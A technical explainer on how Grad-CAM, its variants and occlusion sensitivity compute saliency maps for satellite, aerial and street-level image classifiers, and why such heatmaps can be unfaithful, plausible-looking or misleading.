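# Grad-CAM and occlusion saliency maps for classifiers of satellite, aerial and street-level images

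## What the classifiers do and what a saliency map claims

A saliency map is a grid of numbers the size of an image, usually drawn as a heatmap. Each number scores how much that location mattered to one output of a model. Researchers overlay these maps on satellite, aerial and street-level images to find out what a classifier responds to, such as whether a network that labels a tile "forest" responds to the trees or to a nearby river. Two common methods are Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network, and occlusion sensitivity, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how far the output falls. Their heatmaps look similar, and it is easy to read too much into either.

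### From pixels to a class score

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The input is a stack of grids, one for each colour or spectral band, with a brightness value in every cell. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three cells by three, across the stack. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps. A function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, and the next layer takes the result as its input.

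Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while filters in later layers tend to respond to textures and parts of objects. The feature maps also shrink through the network. ResNet-50, a widely used network, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells by the end of its last convolutional layer, so each cell corresponds to a sizeable area of the original image. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean. For each class, the final layer multiplies the 2,048 means by that class's weights and adds up the results. The sum is the class score, or logit, which has no fixed range.

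A further step turns the scores into probabilities. When an image can have only one label, this step is usually the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over all classes. For example, scores of 2.0 for forest, 1.0 for water and −1.0 for road give a forest probability of 0.71. If the image is edited so that only the water score changes, rising to 3.0, the forest probability drops to 0.27 even though the forest score is still 2.0. A map of the forest *probability* can therefore highlight places that affect only the water score.

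When an image can have several labels, each score usually goes through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), so each class's probability doesn't depend on the other classes' scores. But the sigmoid flattens out at high scores. A score of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997 and a score of 5 gives 0.993, so an edit to the image that lowers the score from 8 to 5 barely changes the probability.

A saliency map can therefore be computed from different model outputs, and Grad-CAM and occlusion do not always use the same one. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods in remote sensing (the observation of the Earth from aircraft and satellites), describes Grad-CAM as a calculation on the class score. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) defines occlusion sensitivity by the drop in the model's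 prediction certainty. Two maps of the same tile may disagree partly because they measure different quantities.

The gradient of a class score measures how sharply the score responds to a change in one cell of a feature map. It is the change in the score divided by a tiny change in the cell's value, with every other cell in that layer's feature maps held fixed. A gradient of 0.3 means that raising the cell by 0.1 adds about 0.03 to the score. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for every cell in a single backward sweep, so gradient methods need little compute. Gradients describe the effect of small changes for one image in one model, which can differ a good deal from the effect of removing a whole region.

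### Two kinds of picture

Researchers designed most explanation methods for ordinary photographs. Overhead images differ from these in several ways, according to Höhl and colleagues: the camera looks straight down or nearly so, a single image can cover thousands of square kilometres, and many sensors record wavelengths that the eye cannot see. Some instruments, such as radar, send out their own signal and produce kinds of shadows and distortions that cameras do not.

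The usual task is multi-label scene classification, in which the model assigns each tile all the land-cover classes it contains. Klotz and colleagues used BigEarthNet, a dataset of 549,488 Sentinel-2 satellite images from ten European countries, each with one or more of 19 class labels. They gave the model all the available spectral bands instead of only the three that make a colour picture. They also used DeepGlobe Multi-Label, which has colour images of 120 by 120 pixels at half a metre per pixel, so each covers a patch of ground 60 metres across. The field, the road and the woodland in such a tile may each be a label, so none of them is background in the way a lawn is in a photo of a dog.

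Street-level photographs are closer to the images the methods were designed for, with perspective, a horizon, and distinct objects at different distances. *Urban Visual Intelligence* (Zhang, Salazar-Miranda et al., 2024), a review of how researchers study cities with such pictures, describes three sources: map services such as Google Street View, crowdsourced sites such as Flickr and Mapillary, and collections that researchers make for one project. Much of the map-service imagery comes from a camera on the roof of a car, so the viewpoint is the middle of the road at a near-constant height, and traces of the vehicle or camera can appear in the frame. Those traces may differ between countries, which matters if the task is to guess where a photograph was taken.

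The tasks are also more varied for street-level images than for overhead ones. Some models sort scenes by type, such as residential neighbourhood, highway or park. Others predict how safe a street looks to people. For such perceptions, Zhang and colleagues point to Place Pulse, an online platform where 80,000 volunteers gave more than a million ratings to street views of 56 cities. Other models predict house prices or crime rates. One model tells eighteen cities apart, and researchers treat its mistakes as a measure of how alike two cities look.

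Some labels describe things a person can outline in an aerial image, such as a forest, while others, such as a house price, can't be outlined. This difference has large consequences later on.

### Three ways to read a heatmap

Suppose a network predicts house prices from street photographs, and its heatmap highlights the street trees. The modest reading is that the predicted price depends partly on those pixels and would change if they changed. A reader may also take the map to show where the labelled thing is in the picture, which makes sense for "ship" or "forest" but has no clear meaning for a price. A city planner would like a third, causal reading, that trees raise the value of a house and the city should plant more of them.

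Only the dependence reading is about the model. The pointing reading is about what the image contains, and the causal reading is about what happens in the street itself.

Höhl and colleagues write that explanation methods "do not provide the cause". A standard model learns correlations from observational data, in which features occur together for many reasons and their common causes are often unrecorded. Rich streets, for example, may have both more trees and more expensive houses. A network that uses trees as a sign of wealth would then predict prices well, and an accurate heatmap would highlight the trees, but planting more of them might not raise prices. Höhl and colleagues add that an explanation can fit a researcher's hypothesis without proving it. They do think maps can help experts notice correlations worth investigating properly, which seems right.

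Even the dependence reading is usually too imprecise. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the maps are for, and separates the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". In land cover classification, a whole canopy may bear on why a tile counts as forest, while only the texture of the crowns bears on why it counts as coniferous rather than broad-leaved forest. When a heatmap is printed without its question, readers have to guess which kind it addresses.

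### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

A classifier might label an image "ship" because it finds water. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) found a similar case in a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network, on ordinary photographs. The paper used heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the model's output into shares and passes them back through the model. For almost all the boat samples, the model's decision depended mainly on water at the bottom of the image. The same model recognised horses by a copyright watermark that recurred in the dataset. Removing the watermark did not change the prediction or heatmap of a neural network in the same comparison.

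The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse of around 1900 that seemed to be able to count. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a Clever Hans model is a hazard because it does well on its test set, where boats sit on water, but fails on a sailing boat on a trailer. Water here is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of what the label means.

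Three terms describe how good a map of this classifier is, and they can come apart.

Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, proposes that a faithful map for an image should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. For the classifier that relies on water, a faithful map is bright on the sea and dark on the ship.

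Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language models, defines it as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and argues that conflating it with faithfulness is dangerous. Most viewers would expect a ship map to be bright on the ship, so they would probably reject the faithful map.

Localisation is how well the bright part of the map overlaps a reference outline of the labelled class. One of the localisation measures Klotz and colleagues use is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that falls inside the outline. The faithful map of the water-reliant classifier would score close to zero.

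If the map for the same classifier highlighted the hull instead, viewers would approve and the overlap score would be excellent, but the map would be wrong because the classifier doesn't use the hull. The map could even be identical, pixel for pixel, to the correct map of a better classifier that does. Distinguishing the two cases requires changing the image or the model and observing the effect, because the heatmaps look the same. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case, at least when it has legal consequences.

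Plausibility and localisation can also diverge. A viewer may find a map that highlights the water around a ship reasonable, because ships float, even though the map misses the ship's outline entirely. Klotz and colleagues make a related criticism of localisation measures, which don't account for labels that typically occur together, such as ship and sea. A low overlap score may therefore mean that the map is bad, or that it correctly shows a model relying on context.

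Some recent evidence suggests that this can happen in practice. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied explanation-guided learning, in which explanations are used during training to steer what a model relies on, in a setting with a planted shortcut. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that relied on it less did not reliably have more plausible explanations. The comparison covered six explanation methods, including occlusion but not Grad-CAM, and a planted shortcut may be cleaner than anything in a real satellite archive. Still, the results count against treating a sensible-looking map as proof that a model relies on the right features.

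### How often researchers check

That habit is widespread in remote sensing. For a review published in a journal in December 2024, Höhl and colleagues searched three literature databases for papers from January 2017 to October 2023, kept 147 after screening, and added 60 from their own libraries. Only 15 of these publications evaluated their explanations with quantitative metrics by the review's count, or 16 according to Klotz and colleagues. Höhl and colleagues conclude that over 90 per cent of the studies offered only anecdotal evaluation, which in practice tends to mean a few example maps and a comment on how sensible they look. In agricultural monitoring, they found no study with quantitative metrics and one small user study.

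Anecdotes are weak evidence here because an author who picks the examples can pick flattering ones. Höhl and colleagues point out that even an honest author is subject to confirmation bias, favouring explanations that fit expectations and passing over those that do not. Inspection by eye tests whether an explanation is plausible, whereas these papers were mostly written to learn about the model.

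Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because there is no known correct answer for what a trained network relies on, so a study has nothing to check its maps against directly. Höhl and colleagues also note that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations. Substitutes such as deletion tests, which remove pixels in the order a map ranks them and track how the output changes, have faults too.

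The figure of 16 comes from a review of every kind of explanation method, so the rate of testing for Grad-CAM and occlusion in particular could be higher or lower than the overall rate. In the review's tally, 94 publications used local approximation methods, which fit a simpler model around a single prediction, often to explain models that are not neural networks. Another 72 used the family that includes Grad-CAM, and 56 used the family that includes occlusion. Höhl and colleagues also excluded pictures taken on the ground, so their count does not cover street-level studies.

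## How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines two older kinds of saliency map. One takes gradients back to the input pixels. The other sums feature maps, but works only for networks with a particular arrangement of final layers.

### Input gradients and class activation maps

The simplest gradient map measures how sharply the class score responds to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of a pixel's weight is then a natural measure of its importance. A deep network's score is much more complicated, but for images very close to a given image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

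S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass computes w, which holds a value for every pixel in every colour band. At each pixel, the map keeps the largest absolute value across the bands. This discards the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it.

These maps have fine detail, but they are noisy and depend little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM*, which introduced the method, that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes in the same photo are nearly identical. This is a serious drawback when a researcher wants separate maps for the forest, road and water labels on one tile.

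Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, needs a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z for the number of cells in a map, and wₖ for the weight that links feature map k to the class. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

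y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Swapping the order of the two sums gives

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The part in brackets is the class activation map at (i, j). Its mean over all cells is the class score, so the map shows exactly how much each cell added to the score. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was bright on the rounded top, and the map for "palace" on the flat part below.

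AlexNet and VGG, two popular networks at the time, do not end this way. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of both, add a new convolutional layer followed by pooling and a linear layer, and retrain the networks. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the same kind of map for any convolutional network, without changing or retraining it. Their procedure has seven steps.

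1. Choose an output y, usually the class score, and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the image through the network, then use backpropagation to get the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell of every feature map in that layer.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over all positions. This gives one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results: Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j).
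5. Replace negative values with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
6. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.
7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and colour them.

In ResNet-50, step 2 produces about 100,000 gradients, and step 3 reduces them to 2,048 weights. Step 6 then stretches each cell of the 7 by 7 map over roughly 32 by 32 pixels. The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that it typically needs a tenth of the computation of methods that classify many altered copies of the image.

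The weight αₖ estimates how strongly the class score depends on channel k over the image as a whole. Class activation mapping also has one weight per channel, because global average pooling leaves no other possibility. In other networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and step 3 throws the differences away. (The same step causes trouble when one overhead tile holds several objects of a class.)

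The output y can be anything with a gradient, such as a class score or a predicted house price. Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for the words of a caption and for answers to questions about a picture. In a multi-label model where each class has its own sigmoid, using the probability p instead of the score doesn't change the final map. It multiplies every gradient by the same number, p(1 − p), and the rescaling in step 7 cancels that factor. With a softmax the choice matters, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores.

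### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two channels of 2 by 2 cells, and a single linear layer follows it directly, with a separate weight for every cell of every channel. The gradients of the class score are then those weights, and each cell's true contribution to the score is its activation times its gradient, summed over the channels.

| Cell | Channel 1 activation | Channel 1 gradient | Channel 2 activation | Channel 2 gradient | True contribution | Grad-CAM |
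|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

The gradients of channel 1 average (1 + 0 + 0 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125, and those of channel 2 average 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's activations by its average gradient, which gives 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 at the top left and 0.5 × 2 = 1 at the top right.

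The map peaks in the wrong place. The top-left cell adds 4 to the score but is half as bright as the top-right cell, which adds only 1. The error is worse for the bottom-right cell, which lowers the score by 2 but appears as helpful as the top-left cell. Setting the bottom-right cell's activations to zero would raise the score from 3 to 5, again leaving out the constant.

The problem is channel 1, which is active in two places and raises the class score in one but lowers it in the other. Its average weight of 0.125 is wrong for both. This could also happen in a street-level model without global average pooling. A smooth grey texture might be evidence for "highway" at the bottom of the frame, where the road is, and against it at the top, where the texture is more likely to be an overcast sky.

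### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw. They point out that after averaging, each channel's share of the map must have the same pattern as its feature map, or the exact inverse if the weight is negative. Any change of sign or size at individual cells is lost. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies every activation by its own gradient first and only then adds up the channels:

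H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the worked example this gives 4, 1, 0 and −2, which are the true contributions. They match because, when one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the network adds up these same products to get the class score. Draelos and Carin have no proof that the products equal the true contributions in networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They knew of no gradient method that gives class-specific maps with that guarantee for every architecture.

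Even where the proof holds, it covers less than the word "faithful" might suggest. It applies to cells of the last feature maps, each of which depends on a wide area of pixels. The product also measures each activation relative to zero, so an inactive channel adds nothing to the map. If a network scores "forest" highly partly because a water channel is inactive, the map does not show that the absence of water helped the prediction.

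Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 altered to remove global average pooling. They measured the distance between each map and the locations that the model used. For all 20 classes, the distance was zero for HiResCAM and above zero for Grad-CAM. This shows that the two methods produce different maps on trained networks, but it isn't independent evidence for HiResCAM, because the proof makes HiResCAM's own map the reference.

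Grad-CAM maps matched the outlines of the labelled objects better than HiResCAM maps did. Their average overlap was 31.8 per cent against 29.1 on the ResNet, and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet. The researchers also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, with five workers judging each pair. For most classes, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. The averaging that makes Grad-CAM less faithful also tends to make its maps look better, so anyone choosing between the two methods by eye or by overlap would probably pick the less faithful one.

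### Where the two methods agree

The criticism does not touch every Grad-CAM map. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, each cell of feature map k affects the class score only through the mean of that map. Its gradient is therefore

∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z

The right-hand side doesn't contain i or j, so the gradient is the same at every position and its average is αₖ = wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then both give (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) before dropping negative values. This is the original class activation map multiplied by 1/Z, a factor that the rescaling removes. In the worked example, channel 1 has a gradient of 1 in one corner and −0.5 in another, which cannot occur in such a network.

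ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet all have this ending. For a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map at the output of the last block. The two methods do not agree for VGG-16. They also differ at earlier layers of a ResNet, because the gradients there have passed back through further convolutions and ReLUs and generally vary from cell to cell. A researcher who uses an earlier layer to get a sharper map loses the exact breakdown of the score.

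*On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of automated wildlife monitoring in aerial images, uses HiResCAM and a related method, LayerCAM, instead of Grad-CAM because both keep the gradients separate for each location. It argues that this precision matters when animals are small, faint or partly hidden. The maps come from the last block of the convolutional part of Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws boxes around objects. More layers lie between that block and the class score, so Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't apply, although the maps may well be sharper.

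### Other variants

Most descendants of Grad-CAM keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change where the weights come from.

Grad-CAM++ (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted average of only the positive ones, to keep small objects from fading in the map. In the paper's invented example, three feature maps detect parts of the same class in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear fainter.

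XGrad-CAM also uses a weighted average. According to the formula in *Cluster-CAM* (2023), it weights each cell's gradient by that cell's share of the channel's total activation. In the worked example, the map's total is correct, at 3, but the cell values are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the harmful cell still looks helpful.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map, masks the image with it, and sets the channel's weight by the class score of the masked image. Wang and colleagues argue that gradients can vanish, and that channels with large gradient weights sometimes have little effect on the output. Their method needs one forward pass per channel, or 2,048 passes for ResNet-50's last block.

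The original Grad-CAM paper also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map pixel by pixel by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified input gradient that passes back only positive signals. The result shows fine detail, such as a cat's stripes, but guided backpropagation produces convincing pictures even for networks with random weights.

Unlike Grad-CAM, Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses no gradient and no class score. It takes the first principal component of the feature maps, which is roughly the spatial pattern that accounts for most of the activation. A tile labelled forest, road and water therefore gets the same map for all three labels. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM doesn't reflect what contributes to the class prediction.

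Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this independence as a strength. They added adversarial noise to photographs, which is too slight for people to notice but makes a network give the wrong label, and the Eigen-CAM maps in their examples hardly changed. That stability may be useful for finding objects, but a map that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot explain why the prediction changed.

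### Bright areas that cannot affect the output

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) examines how badly these methods can go wrong on a trained network. It uses a classifier built so that the bottom of the image has no effect on its output, which means part of the correct map is known in advance.

They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of those maps to the next layer. The cells in the remaining five rows draw on pixels well below their own position, so much of the lower half of the image can still influence the result. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the output.

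The researchers trained this network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classifies images reasonably well despite the blocked weights. Its first guess was correct for 66.5 per cent of the validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without blocked weights.

The test used two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone at the bottom. In the first set, the bottom strip of one photograph replaced the bottom strip of another from the same class. For the second set, an image generator drew one animal on top of another. A faithful map would be dark in the dead zone, even when an animal is clearly visible there.

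The score below is the square root of the sum of the squared map values in the dead zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map, times 100. It is therefore not the percentage of the map's brightness that falls in the dead zone. A map with the same brightness everywhere would score 49.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
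| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM put some brightness in regions the network could not have used. Grad-CAM put a moderate amount there. Its score of 22.7 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the map's summed squares, but the amount varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the spliced photographs. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map would.

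This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. Suppose a channel responds to fur and the network uses that response in the upper part of the image. The channel gets a positive weight, which multiplies its activations everywhere, including on the second animal at the bottom. Score-CAM has the same weakness even though it uses no gradients, so replacing the gradients is not enough to fix it.

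Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a small network with random weights, in which the linear layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the ignored half. This alone is a weak result, because step 5 makes negative values impossible and any random variation then makes the average positive. The size of their lower bound is more informative. It grows with the brightness of the patch and roughly with the square root of the number of filters.

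HiResCAM avoided false highlights in this test, which gave it a perfect score, but it may have missed areas that mattered. Its map was blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only the bottom 24 per cent has no influence on the output. Pixels in the band between can change the output through cells higher up.

This failure cannot occur at the last block of a standard ResNet, where global average pooling gives every position the same weight, so nobody could block off the bottom rows this way. The experiment is best read as proof that a bright area can have had no influence at all, at least in VGG-style networks, and not as an estimate of how often that happens in published maps.

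### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their main layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. The common ViT-B/16 model uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Attention layers then repeatedly mix information between the tokens. In the standard design, an extra class token gathers information from the others, and the final linear layer takes only that token as input.

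To apply Grad-CAM, a researcher sets aside the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. The researcher then treats each of the 768 numbers in a token as a channel and follows the same seven steps as before.

In a transformer that classifies from a class token, the class score does not depend on the patch tokens at the output of the last block, so their gradients are all zero and the map is empty. Grad-CAM therefore has to take gradients from an earlier point, commonly the input to the last attention layer. Those gradients differ from token to token, so averaging them loses information, as it does in VGG-16. Some transformers instead average the patch tokens before the linear layer, and the gradients at that final step are the same for every patch token.

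A token's position in a transformer is also a weaker guide to which pixels influenced it. A cell in a convolutional feature map depends mostly on the pixels around it, whereas attention can carry information across the whole image in a single layer. By the last block, the token for a patch of forest may hold much information about the river across the tile. A bright patch on the map therefore shows that the token mattered, but not necessarily that the pixels under it did.

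Partly for such reasons, some researchers use methods designed for transformers. Kibria and Lafond (2026) used two of them on ViT-B/16 in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. The first, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the result. As with Eigen-CAM, its map does not depend on the class. They accept this because each of their photographs shows a single labelled bird, but that reasoning would not apply to a satellite tile with five land-cover labels. The second method, which they describe as related to Grad-CAM, multiplies the attention weights by gradients of the class score, so its map is specific to a class.

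One study compared models that had first learned to write captions with models that had learned only to classify, after giving both the same final training on about 6,000 bird photographs. Both kinds of map showed the caption-trained models focusing more on annotated parts such as beaks and wings and less on the background, even though captioning had not improved accuracy. Masking the brightest patches also reduced the caption-trained models' confidence more than that of the other models.

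The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they use the same attention weights, so they could share the same errors. Draelos and Carin argue that a map's overlap with an object is informative about a model only if the map is known to be faithful, and neither rollout method has a proof of faithfulness. The masking result is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the image and observing the output. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to geospatial transformers, partly because a land-cover tile often has no background to compare with.

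### What the finished heatmap hides

Three ordinary choices shape every Grad-CAM picture, and none of them is visible in it.

The first choice is which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it best balances meaningful features and spatial detail. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, they found that maps from shallower layers located the object progressively worse. In a ResNet with 200 layers, maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar, with larger changes where the dimensions of the feature maps change. These comparisons were based on how well the maps located the object, or on which were "best looking", and not on how well they reflected the model. If an early layer gives a scattered map, the network's early features may really be scattered.

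A late layer also loses detail. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to get maps of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, and found that localisation improved. On the coarser grid, a narrow road and the verge beside it fall into the same cell. Interpolation then turns the cell into a smooth blob that may seem to follow the road's edge, although the map contains no information at that scale.

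Dropping negative values hides the evidence against a class. If open water lowers the score for "forest", the finished map shows it in the same colour as a patch that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by its effect on localisation. The map failed to locate the object in 59.65 per cent of images with the step and 74.98 per cent without it. That is a good reason to drop negative values when the aim is to find objects, but they also matter for learning what the model relies on, and a two-colour map could show them.

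The same paper offers a partial remedy. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a second map, which shows the regions whose removal should make the model more confident in the class. Some information is still lost because both maps add the channels together. A cell where one channel contributes +5 and another −5 is zero in both maps, the same as a cell where no channel contributes.

Rescaling sets each map's highest value to 1, whether it started as 40 or 0.04, so the map no longer shows how strong the evidence was. A map for "water" will have a bright peak even on a tile where the model gives water a probability of 1 per cent, as long as one cell is above zero. The forest and road maps of one tile can also look equally intense when the evidence for the road was very weak.

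Selvaraju and colleagues added adversarial noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave the class "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent and each animal a probability below one in a quadrillion. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness to noise, and the maps may indeed reflect the class scores accurately, since a softmax probability can collapse simply because another class's score has risen sharply. But a reader who saw only the two heatmaps could not tell that the model had given both animals almost no probability.

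The values discarded by rescaling are useful. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues used the highest value of each map, before rescaling, to decide whether a class proposed by the network was in the picture. Grad-CAM was correct 70.58 per cent of the time, counting both correct rejections and peaks that fell on the right object, against 60.30 per cent for a competing method. It would be easy to print each map's highest original value and the class score next to the heatmap, and using one colour scale for all of a model's maps would let readers compare them.

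## How occlusion sensitivity computes a map

Unlike Grad-CAM, which needs access to a network's feature maps and gradients, occlusion sensitivity only needs the model's outputs for edited images. It therefore works on any classifier, including one supplied without its weights.

### The procedure

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network recognised objects themselves or only their surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable label, which changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but left a ball in view.

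In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated feature map responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel changed the output most. A strong activation is therefore a poor guide to what the output depends on. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model locates objects, though they showed only three photographs.

Their map plotted the probability against the position of the square. The version that Klotz and colleagues define for satellite and aerial images gives every pixel its own value:

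1. Choose an output f, a window size, a stride (how far the window moves each time) and a baseline value to put in place of the covered pixels.
2. Run the model on the original image x and record f(x).
3. Place the window in one corner, replace the pixels under it with the baseline value, and run the model again.
4. Subtract the new output from f(x). A positive result means that the output fell, and a negative one that it rose.
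5. Move the window by one stride and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
6. Give each pixel the average fall over all the windows that covered it.

As a formula, the value at row i and column j is

M(i, j) = (1/n(i, j)) Σ_Ω [ f(x) − f(x_Ω) ]

The sum runs over the windows Ω that cover the pixel, n(i, j) is the number of those windows, and x_Ω is the image with window Ω replaced. Unlike Grad-CAM, the formula keeps negative values.

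In the last step, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adds up the drops in score instead of averaging them. When windows overlap, many more of them cover a pixel near the middle of the image than one at a corner, so summing makes the middle brighter even if every window causes the same drop.

### Window size, stride and cost

Klotz and colleagues used a window of 50 by 50 pixels and a stride of 10 pixels. On an image of 120 by 120 pixels, the window fits in (120 − 50)/10 + 1 = 8 positions in each direction, or 64 in total. At each position, the window hides 2,500 of the 14,400 pixels, about 17 per cent of the image. It covers a square of ground 25 metres across on a DeepGlobe tile and 500 metres across on a Sentinel-2 tile with 10-metre pixels.

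Computing the map takes 65 runs of the model, including the one on the original image. The same runs can produce a map for every class, because each run returns all the class outputs. Grad-CAM needs a separate backward pass for each class, but it was still much faster when Klotz and colleagues timed both methods.

The map has 14,400 pixels but is computed from only 64 measurements. The same windows cover every pixel in a 10 by 10 block, so the map contains at most 144 different values. A corner block gets its value from a single window, while a block near the centre gets the average from 25 windows.

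Averaging also spreads a small cue over a large area. Suppose the output depends on only one of those blocks, near the centre, and falls by the same amount whenever a window covers it. Any pixel that shares a window with the block then gets a positive value. The map peaks at the block, but it is positive over an area of 90 by 90 pixels, which is 56 per cent of the tile, while the block fills 0.7 per cent.

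Smaller windows reduce this spread. The table gives the cost of several settings for a 120 by 120 image.

| Window | Stride | Positions | Share of image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 10 | 64 | 17.4% |
| 50 × 50 | 1 | 5,041 | 17.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 10 | 121 | 2.8% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 144 | 0.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 12,321 | 0.7% |
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 14,400 | 0.007% |

The computing time depends mostly on the stride. In the lecture notes *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret moves a 32 by 32 square across photographs with a stride of 2. On a 224 by 224 image, the usual input size for the VGG19 network in that example, this takes 97 × 97 = 9,409 runs of the network. A short stride makes the map smoother, but a large square still blurs it.

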